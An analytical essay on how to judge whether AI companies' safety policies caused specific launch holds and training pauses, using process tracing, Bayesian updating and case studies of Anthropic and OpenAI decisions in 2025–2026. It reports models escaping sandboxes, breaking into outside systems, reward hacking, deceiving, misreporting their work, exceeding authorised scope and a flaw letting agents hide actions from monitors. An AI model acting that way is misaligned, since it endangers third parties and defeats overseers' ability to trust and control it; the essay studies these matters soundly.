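Reviewers have to make all their provisional decisions before any of them receives a text. Otherwise, the policy pages that a reviewer read with the first case would influence her provisional decision on the second.

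The main outcome is the share of decisions that change between the provisional and final versions, compared across the groups. If the policy group changes 36 of its 200 decisions (18%) and the other group changes 12 of its 200 (6%), the estimated effect of the text is 12 percentage points. The second group is necessary because some people change their minds on a second reading regardless of what they read in between. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier for decisions by the same reviewer, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 22.5 points, so forty reviewers would be barely enough to detect an effect of this size.

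The provisional decision reveals changes that a comparison of hold rates would miss. If the policy leads ten reviewers to hold a launch they would have approved, and ten others to approve one they would have held, the hold rate stays the same even though 20 decisions changed. The matched pairs show whether those changes went in the direction the policy requires or the text just made reviewers more cautious about everything.

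Writing down a provisional decision may affect the result, since people don't like to contradict themselves. With enough reviewers, the analyst could add a third group that gets the policy from the start and records only a final decision. If that group follows the policy more often than the group that recorded a provisional decision before seeing it, the main comparison probably understates the effect of the policy's text.

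A company that already logs planned release dates and safeguards for live proposals could treat those entries as provisional decisions, provided managers record them before the safety review. This wouldn't be an experiment, and managers who know the policy would already have taken it into account in their plans.

Even a well-run trial of past cases would leave a lot unmeasured. Many reviewers will know the policy before they start, so withholding the text from one group won't remove the policy's influence on that group. Nobody will be waiting for the reviewers' answers, and no colleague will argue with them. The largest omission is any effect the policy had before the case file existed, such as getting money for filters early or discouraging a team from making a risky proposal.

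## How can one decision be attributed to the policy rather than to other causes?

To find out why a particular launch was delayed, an investigator has to reconstruct the decision from emails, minutes and drafts, because neither a before-and-after comparison nor an experiment can explain an individual delay. The investigator then asks which explanation best fits those documents.

Political scientists use process tracing to work out what caused a single decision. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analysed in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under one explanation than another. A memo that calls safety important isn't diagnostic, because people write such memos whatever their reasons for a decision.

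One of Collier's examples is Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that horror at their use had grown into a taboo that influenced policymakers. Before weighing the taboo against other explanations, she had to establish that the horrified reaction happened, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Similarly, someone investigating a safety policy should establish who knew about a requirement, and when, before asking whether it changed a decision.

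### Rival causes and what they predict

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 3 June. On 20 May, test results put it above the policy's biology threshold, so the company can't release it to outside users without working filters, and the filters are late. On 22 May, the launch manager cites the threshold in a memo. On 25 May, the largest customer also demands filters. On 27 May, a vice president moves the launch to 24 June, when the filters are ready. The policy may have caused the three-week delay, but so may several other causes, such as the customer's demand.

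| Possible cause | What the decision record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Someone raises the requirement before 27 May, and the launch goes ahead once the filters meet it | The company waits for a safeguard that the policy doesn't require |
| A law | Lawyers join the discussion, and the delay applies only where the law does | The same delay in countries without such a law |
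| A customer | Sales staff discuss the contract, and the filters match the customer's specification | The vice president had settled on the delay before the customer wrote |
| A competitor | Messages compare launch dates or safeguards | Nobody involved knew of the competitor's plans |
| An incident | The new safeguards address what went wrong in the incident | The plan to delay is older than the incident |
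| Leaders' own worries | A leader asks for filters before anyone mentions the threshold, or asks for more than the policy requires | The same leader had argued for launching on time |
| An unfinished product | Engineers report faults unrelated to safety | Everything except the filters was ready on 3 June |

As with a before-and-after comparison, the investigator should write down her predictions before reading the messages, because a few thousand of them will contain something to support almost any explanation.

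Missing evidence can matter too. Collier teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a guard dog doesn't bark on the night a racehorse disappears. Collier treats the silence as a weak clue that the dog knew whoever took the horse. Similarly, if a law caused the delay, lawyers would normally appear in the discussion, so their absence is evidence against that explanation. That evidence is much weaker if the lawyers usually give their advice by phone.

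The end of a launch delay can be better evidence of its cause than the start. People often give several reasons for delaying a launch, but it usually goes ahead when the reason that mattered goes away. If the filters the policy requires pass their tests on 10 June, but the model doesn't ship until the customer signs a contract on the 24th, the policy probably didn't cause those last two weeks of delay.

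### Van Evera's four tests

Evidence varies in how much it can prove. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests, which Collier sorts by whether failing the test rules out an explanation and whether passing confirms it.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example from the June launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The launch memo uses the policy's vocabulary |
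| Hoop | Still possible, but not confirmed | Eliminated | The requirement existed, at least in draft, before 27 May |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | On 26 May the vice president writes privately, "I'd ship on the 3rd if the policy let us" |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated | The company learns that the requirement doesn't apply, and ships at once without filters |

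An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in consideration. For example, a requirement that nobody had thought of by 27 May can't have caused a decision made that day. Passing this test does little to show that the requirement caused the decision, because the requirement would have existed before 27 May even if everyone had ignored it.

Failing a smoking-gun test makes the policy only a little less likely to be the cause, because most vice presidents don't write down what they would do if the policy allowed it. A message passes the test only if the vice president who wrote it had no reason to fake it. In a statement to the board or the press, she might credit the policy to make the company look principled.

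In the doubly decisive example, the company discovers on 5 June that it has misread the policy and that this model doesn't need filters, and nothing else has changed. If the requirement was the only thing holding the launch back, the model should go out almost immediately, but if the customer or the vice president's own worries were the reason, it should keep waiting. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evidence this strong is rarely available. Even here, the launch might stay on 24 June although the requirement had caused the delay, because the marketing team had already booked that date.

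Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the category a piece of evidence belongs in depends on what the investigator already knows. The vice president's message is a smoking gun if she is candid with her colleagues, but closer to a straw in the wind if she regularly blames the policy for delays she wanted anyway.

### A Bayesian version

Investigators can treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. In an addendum from 2019, Collier recommends newer work that does this with Bayesian statistics, which update a probability as each piece of evidence comes in. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

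odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the policy changed the decision / probability if it didn't)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1:1 that the policy mattered in the June launch, because she has no reason to favour either answer. She estimates the probability that a memo naming the threshold was written before the decision as 0.6 if the policy mattered and 0.15 if it didn't. For a customer demand for the same filters, her estimates are 0.3 and 0.6 respectively.

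| Evidence | If the policy mattered | If it didn't | Ratio | Odds | Probability that the policy mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Memo names the threshold before the decision | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| Customer demands the same filters | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 2:1 | 0.67 |

The largest customer's demand makes it less likely that the policy caused the delay, because the demand is an obvious alternative cause. The probability falls only modestly because customers also make demands when the policy would have delayed the launch anyway.

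A result of 0.67 means that, given these assumptions, there is about a two-in-three chance that the launch would have gone differently without the policy. It doesn't mean that the policy was two-thirds responsible for the delay. If the investigator reached 0.67 for each of six holds, she would estimate that the policy changed about four of them, but she couldn't say which four.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others as they were.

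| Changed assumption | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| The memo had a probability of 0.05 if the policy didn't matter | 0.86 |
| The memo had a probability of 0.30 if the policy didn't matter | 0.50 |
| A template names the threshold in every memo | 0.33 |
| The customer's demand was equally likely either way | 0.80 |
| The starting odds were 1:4 | 0.33 |
| The starting odds were 4:1 | 0.89 |

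Small differences between analysts' estimates can also add up to a large difference in the result. One analyst might put the memo at 0.7 against 0.1 and the demand at 0.4 against 0.5, which gives 0.85. Another might choose 0.5 against 0.25 and 0.2 against 0.6, which gives 0.40. Both sets look reasonable, so the investigator should publish the range with her central estimate.

She can use past decisions to choose better numbers. To estimate how often memos name a threshold when the policy doesn't matter, she could look at launches that were delayed for clearly unrelated reasons, such as a data centre fault. If 3 of 20 memos from those launches named a threshold early, 0.15 is a reasonable estimate, though a sample that small is also consistent with rates from about 0.03 to 0.38.

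She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two other managers copied the threshold from the first memo into their own, the three memos count as one piece of evidence. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 4 three times instead of once, giving a final probability of 0.97 instead of 0.67.

If the customer asked for filters after reading the company's published policy, the policy may have delayed the launch by prompting that request. The evaluator should find out what led to the request before counting it as a rival cause.

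### When several causes were necessary

The delay in June may not have a single cause. In the 2019 addendum, Collier notes that his original article treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, while later work also covers compatible ones. Suppose the launch was delayed because the model tested above the threshold, the policy required filters for such models, the filters were late, and the vice president was willing to enforce the rule. If any one of these had been different, the launch would have gone ahead on 3 June.

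Contribution analysis, a method from program evaluation, can help investigate whether the policy contributed to a decision. In *Contribution analysis*, Mayne (2008) recommends it when an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator states the causal question and sets out a theory of change, which describes how the program is supposed to produce its result and where that could fail. She uses the existing evidence to write a "contribution story", an account of what the program added. Then she seeks more evidence about the weakest parts of the story and revises it.

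The policy may have delayed the June launch in four steps: the launch manager knew the requirement, she raised it, the vice president accepted it, and the launch waited for the filters. The memo of 22 May supports the first two steps. Nothing yet shows that the vice president acted on the memo, so the investigator should look for evidence of that next.

The policy often turns out to be a contributory cause. Mayne's *Making causal claims* describes this as a necessary part of a package of causes that together are enough to produce the result. The policy couldn't have delayed the launch on its own, since it would have allowed a less capable model to ship, but the other three causes wouldn't have delayed it without the policy.

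If a policy was one of several necessary causes, it influenced the decision, because the decision would have been different without it. But if the customer would also have forced a delay until 24 June, the delay would have been the same without the policy, even if the policy was everyone's sincere reason for waiting.

Asking what percentage of a delay the policy caused usually makes little sense when every cause was necessary. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, acknowledges that contribution analysis can't by itself estimate how much each cause mattered, and thinks that question probably has no quantitative answer. If eight delays each needed both a worrying test result and a policy requirement, a company could truthfully credit all eight to its tests and all eight to its policy. Adding the two figures would give 16 delays when there were only eight.

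### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it had applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

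Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the decision came about. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to launch under the ordinary protections, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, whether or not tests showed it had to. It wanted to have the protections ready before they might be required and to start improving them early. Claude Opus 4 then clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

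The main protections against misuse are classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It also added more than 100 security controls to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

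It isn't immediately clear whether the policy required any of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier, says that if the company can't show a model is sufficiently below a threshold, it will act as though the model has crossed it. Anthropic's announcement repeats this rule but also says the policy "allows" its choice. Both can be right, because the policy didn't yet require stronger protections when Anthropic decided to prepare them. It did by the launch, because Anthropic still couldn't rule out the need for them.

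The policy called for a formal report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. If those reports dealt with Claude Opus 4, they probably came after the choice to protect it, and Anthropic would have written them even if it had made that choice for other reasons. Planning documents from the period between the two launches would be much better evidence of why Anthropic made that choice.

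In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, and said it had developed its increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky was more specific that month. He believes that, for the dangerous uses its strongest classifiers cover, Anthropic became more robust to jailbreaks than it would have without something very much like the policy. He had been advising on the policy since about a year after its adoption, and full-time since January 2025, so he was there for much of the work.

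### Karnofsky's explanation

Karnofsky thinks researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he attributes much of the result to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partner companies that offer Claude to run the same protections.

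The people working on protection against jailbreaks had different managers, other urgent priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the policy made everyone aware that the company wanted this protection to be strong, and aware that others knew it too. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of the relevant decisions and met regularly with people across the company. Karnofsky would expect that, without a shared goal, some teams would prioritise the work and others would not, leaving the protection weak because so many parts had to go right.

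If this explanation is right, teams with no particular interest in biological weapons changed their plans after the officer or an adviser asked them to. An investigator could check this in old project schedules and meeting notes. If those teams had already scheduled the work, coordination under the policy probably added less than he thinks.

His claim also doesn't define the baseline, since "something very much like the policy" could include a firm instruction from the chief executive with no published document behind it. His evidence mainly supports the value of a clear goal that leaders back, but it doesn't show that the goal had to be in a published policy with thresholds.

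Karnofsky is quite unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort. His doubt is about the work's effectiveness, but it is also some evidence that the policy influenced the company. If the company put more effort into this work than its staff might have chosen on the merits, something else led it to do so, and the policy is a plausible cause.

His view of the policy's effect on security is more mixed. He believes it prompted a concerted effort, and he approves of the investment in more security staff and capacity. But he worries that focusing on model weight theft may have drawn effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected the company against many threats. If so, the policy would still have influenced security, though possibly for the worse.

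Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without one of its main new measures, limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the engineers who built those limits had the lower standard in mind, the policy didn't strictly require the limits, so an investigator would need design documents that show which interpretation the engineers used.

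### Other explanations for the ASL-3 safeguards

Several other causes could have produced some or all of the same safeguards.

| Possible cause | What the public evidence suggests | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's requirement | Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they might be required | Minutes of the decision made after Claude 3.7 Sonnet; the original proposals for the classifiers |
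| Leaders' worries about the test results | Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests | Leaders' first messages about the results, and the protections they asked for |
| Promises to governments | Anthropic says its policy helps satisfy commitments from 2023 and 2024 | Legal advice on what those commitments required |
| Customers or reputation | The classifiers cover few topics and sometimes block legitimate requests | Contracts, complaints and requests for exemptions |
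| Protecting trade secrets | A stolen model would hurt the business whether or not it was dangerous | Security plans and budgets from before September 2023 |

Customer demand looks like a weak explanation for the classifiers. At launch they covered only biological weapons, and some customers wanted exemptions. A company trying mainly to please customers or avoid embarrassment would probably have targeted problems that come up more often.

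Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections but released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with the ordinary ones. A general promise to customers or governments would more naturally have covered both models. The difference is consistent with the policy, which sets requirements according to what a model can do. It is also consistent with leaders being worried about the more dangerous model, so it doesn't help to separate those two causes.

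The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that leaders were already worried, because the same beliefs could have produced both the policy and the safeguards. People who were worried enough to write a policy about biological weapons in 2023 might have built protections against them in 2025 even without the policy. The best evidence would be a disagreement between what leaders preferred and what the policy required. If they had considered a cheaper, weaker classifier and rejected it because it wouldn't meet the standard, that would be strong evidence that the policy changed the result. The evidence would be much weaker if they had demanded the stronger version before anyone mentioned the standard.

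For some of the security work, dates limit how much can be attributed to the policy. One ASL-3 measure requires a second person to approve access to the weights. A footnote in the May 2025 report cites a July 2023 post that discussed this control two months before Anthropic published its first policy. The published policy therefore can't have been the source of the idea, though it may have led Anthropic to implement the control sooner or more thoroughly.

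The policy's effect on staffing is less clear. Anthropic expected the security standard to take roughly 5–10% of its employees and reported that 5.2% worked in security or closely related roles. A figure just above the minimum is consistent with hiring to reach the target, but Anthropic could also have counted related roles generously or reached 5.2% by coincidence. Hiring requests that mention the target would help show which explanation is right.

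On the public evidence, the policy was probably one of several necessary causes of the strength of the protections against jailbreaks, along with worrying test results, a workable method for building classifiers, and staff whose job was to keep the different teams on track. There is weaker evidence that, without the policy, Anthropic would have released Claude Opus 4 with no extra protection. The evidence that the policy caused the security measures is weaker still, because a company with valuable models would want many of those measures anyway.

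### Interviews as evidence

Documents rarely record what people would have done without the policy, so an investigator will want to ask the people involved. Their answers can be useful, but people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember it as more inevitable than it was. After a successful launch with filters, a manager may forget that she once argued for shipping without them.

Current staff may also say that the policy works because they are loyal to the company or worried about their careers. Former staff have less to lose, but some left because they were unhappy with the company, which can bias them toward saying that the policy doesn't work.

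People who wrote a policy have a reason to believe that it mattered. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and the success with jailbreaks supports his view that ambitious but achievable goals work well. But he also wanted to replace the old policy, which gave him a reason to emphasise its faults. These incentives may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much.

The least useful question is probably "Did the policy change your decision?" To answer it, people have to estimate what they would have decided without the policy, and they can tell from the wording which answer the investigator is interested in. Mayne argues in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* that stakeholders' opinions about a program's contribution shouldn't be central to claims about it. People's actions and plans at the time are better evidence than their opinion of the cause.

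An investigator can start by interviewing the people involved separately and, without mentioning the policy, asking each to describe the weeks before the decision. If someone brings up the policy unprompted, that is stronger evidence than if they agree when the investigator suggests it. Separate interviews also make it harder for people to settle on a shared version, though they may already have one. If four of six people credit the policy, but three of those four are repeating what they read in the same company post, the investigator has closer to two independent accounts than four.

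She should then ask which options people rejected. For the June launch, she could ask who wanted to ship on the 3rd, what they proposed to do about the filters, and what changed their minds. Someone who remembers a plan to release the model to 200 customers without filters can probably say who wrote it, and the investigator can look for the document. She should also speak to whoever lost the argument, since that person has little reason to make the decision sound unanimous.

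Finally, the investigator should check the answers against dated records. Suppose the vice president says she delayed the launch as soon as she read the memo of 22 May. If her calendar shows that on 21 May she told the marketing team about a delay, the memo can't have been what first persuaded her. She may still have heard about the threshold in conversation when the test results came in on the 20th, so the investigator should then ask who told her about the results and what that person said.

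## What do the holds and pauses of 2026 show?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several holds in 2026. Outsiders can't read the memos behind these decisions, but they can compare the companies' public statements with their written policies. Useful questions for each case are whether the policy required the action, whether the company cited the policy before acting or only afterwards, what else could explain the action, and who the account comes from.

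Public posts show only roughly when a company first cited its policy, because an internal memo might have cited it days earlier. Nearly all the accounts also come from the companies, and a company looks better if its hold seems principled than if it seems forced by an incident.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company tying a hold to a named threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from new test results on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. The next day it announced a pause on internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company put Astra at the Critical level on 1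 September and released it two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

The April 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework called for at least some of this. Its requirement for safeguards during development also covers models that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, so it seems to cover a model that might already have reached it. The text also requires OpenAI to halt all further development until it has specified a Critical standard, but the company continued some work on Astra under the new controls and, on 28 August, restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

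Whether this was consistent with the text depends on when OpenAI specified the standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's announcement of the designation still linked to the April 2025 version. The company may have written a Critical standard in an internal document during August. Its posts describe many new controls but rarely how well each had to work, so an outsider can't tell whether the partial pause met the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, had already criticized the framework for leaving unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse at the High level.

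The order of events is consistent with influence, because OpenAI assessed Astra against the framework's definition and then presented the new controls as a consequence. Better evidence comes from how differently OpenAI treated two models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, which applied to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it also began to monitor all other use of Astra with tools.

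The general rule could easily be a response to the July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident doesn't explain the extra rule for Astra as well, since Astra wasn't involved. The monitoring also used a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what the monitored activity used.

Even so, the test results could have led to the extra rule without the policy. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Managers would probably have tightened security after seeing that, even without a Critical threshold. The threshold may still have affected how quickly they acted and which work they paused. Drafts showing what the security team proposed before anyone applied the Critical label would help to separate the policy's effect from that of the test results.

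The law is another possible cause. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, so ignoring its own threshold might have caused legal trouble as well as embarrassment. If so, the law worked partly by giving the policy more force. It is also unclear who applied the threshold. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

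There is a moderate case that the policy influenced Astra's safeguards and a weaker one that it changed the release date. OpenAI reports that it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it doesn't give the original dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also paused training of its newest models twice in 2026, both times after an incident. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

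OpenAI explained the two-week pause slightly differently in its two posts. On 18 August it gave two reasons for slowing down, the incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it connected the pause only to the incident. Neither post gives the dates of the pause, which would help settle which explanation is right. If the pause began in July, OpenAI's conclusion of 6 August can't have caused it, though the conclusion could have delayed the restart.

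OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, while it set and implemented new security requirements. This is close to what the framework's halt clause describes, and the policy may have contributed to the hold. But the incident is enough to explain it, because any company whose models had just broken into someone else's systems would want better security before a bigger run. OpenAI also didn't cite the clause in either post, and it described its new approach as going beyond the framework.

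The September pause had an even more obvious trigger. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training exploited a fault in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused training of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

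During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. Whatever caused the pause, it seems to have led to real repairs, though most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

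The case that the framework influenced the September pause is weak. The framework could be read as requiring the pause, since a model that gets onto the internet probably lacks the safeguards required at the Critical level. But press reports describe the model only as a research model, so it may not have been at that level. When safeguards seem to be failing, the framework explicitly requires OpenAI to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, which doesn't necessarily mean stopping. OpenAI gave the breach as its reason for pausing, and a company without a policy could have paused for the same reason.

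### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, about a week after the breach, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users.

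Jain didn't name a threshold in the remarks that Rai quotes, so an investigator would first have to find out which one the model had missed. There are at least three possibilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in very capable models. It suggests claims the company could use to show that these safeguards are adequate, including that the model reliably follows instructions and that it shows very little deception. The results for GPT-6.1 Astra would weaken both claims. But the framework allows OpenAI to rely on other claims, such as good monitoring or tight limits on what the model can access, so poor results on honesty and scope don't automatically rule out a release.

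The standard could also be one that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident. In November OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". It mentioned new processes, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and stricter requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour. It didn't tie the decision to a capability threshold.

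Finally, ordinary product quality may have been part of the reason. OpenAI expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where it would do complex work with less human help. Customers have good reason to dislike an assistant that misreports its work, even if it could never cause a catastrophe.

The release criteria from before the tests would help to distinguish between these possibilities. If OpenAI had already set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions and the model exceeded it, a written standard probably stopped the launch, whether or not it was part of the framework. If staff chose an acceptable rate after they saw the results, the decision depended mostly on their judgement. Jain's comment that safety and alignment involve "a trade-off" fits judgement slightly better than a fixed limit.

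OpenAI was also under other pressures. It was dealing with the September breach and with public scrutiny of how its experimental models behaved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently joined calls for slower AI development. Its approaching developer conference, however, gave it a reason to have something new to show. The hold may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks. There is a reasonable case that some internal safety standard changed this decision, but only a weak one that the Preparedness Framework did.

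### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026, although it had removed its earlier pledge to pause from its policy in February. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes how the company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) with unreleased models for several weeks. The company also stopped outside organisations' cyber tests of those models and briefly paused its own.

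Anthropic attributed the pauses to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that pausing some training environments gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the August post.

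Nothing in the policy seems to have required this. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. The August post mentions the policy's Risk Reports, but only as a place to find more detail. A company can therefore pause training without a commitment to do so. But this pause was temporary and covered only part of the company's training, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop work on an important model for months without its former pledge.

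Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't triggered the pause either. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An if-then rule depends on tests that detect the danger, but here the company learned of it from the incidents.

A competitor also played a part, because OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found three of its incidents. Anthropic's training pause probably began before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August, since it lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 31 August. Anthropic was therefore probably not copying OpenAI's pause, although Nolan (2026) describes it as the second leading AI company to reveal one.

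Anthropic also described holds that began before the July incidents and so can't have been caused by them. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, because staff were producing new ones faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them.

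That April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Gizmodo reports that around the same time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns.

Anthropic explains these decisions mainly by engineering and security problems. The policy could still have had an indirect effect if it helped to justify funding for the tools or staff that found those problems. Anthropic has been building tools to monitor undesirable behaviour in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, so an investigator could check whether the original requests for money and staff mention the policy. Without such records, the case that the policy influenced these decisions is weak.

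### Launches that went ahead

Looking only at holds would make safety policies seem more influential than they are, so the evidence should include launches that a policy might have slowed but didn't. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Anonymous employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of its preparedness team considered the tests sufficient but admitted that this wasn't the best way to do them.

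The Preparedness Framework was then about five months old. OpenAI might have run fewer tests without it, but there is no sign that it changed the launch date. A requirement to test a model doesn't guarantee enough time for testing if the launch date is already fixed. The 2025 version of the framework still sets no minimum time for testing.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project alleged that the company had left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant this requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

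Both readings have some support in the text. The framework's list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, and it doesn't make this depend on autonomy. The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, does mention long-range autonomy. But the framework's discussion of long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at the High level, which fits the watchdog's reading better. If staff had agreed on the narrower reading long before the launch, they may sincerely have thought that the policy allowed it. If they adopted it only when the safeguards looked likely to cause a delay, they put the schedule ahead of the policy. Dated drafts could show which happened.

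The GPT-6 Astra launch could also be seen as a case where the policy caused too little delay. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, even though the company had written in its framework that it expected an update first. OpenAI decided that its safeguards met the framework's test for release, which is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI placed decoy targets near an assigned task, Sol tried to access them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but the framework doesn't specify what result would have been good enough.

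### Why the public record is unrepresentative

Companies have good reasons to publicise holds. A hold makes them look responsible, and if it delays a product people are waiting for, they may have to explain it anyway. But few people outside the company will notice early filters or dropped proposals, which a working policy may produce more often than holds.

Suppose a company makes 100 in-scope decisions in a year and its policy changes 15 of them. Three of the 15 are holds, eight are launches that go ahead with an extra safeguard, and four are proposals that managers drop. The company also holds three launches because of incidents and two because of customers. It announces only the eight holds.

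| | Decisions | Changed by the policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| All in-scope decisions | 100 | 15 | 15% |

Even an outsider who correctly identified the cause of every announced hold would overestimate the share of decisions that the policy changed, at 38% instead of 15%, and would find only three of the 15 changes. More announced holds wouldn't solve this, because the decisions the outsider misses are of a different kind.

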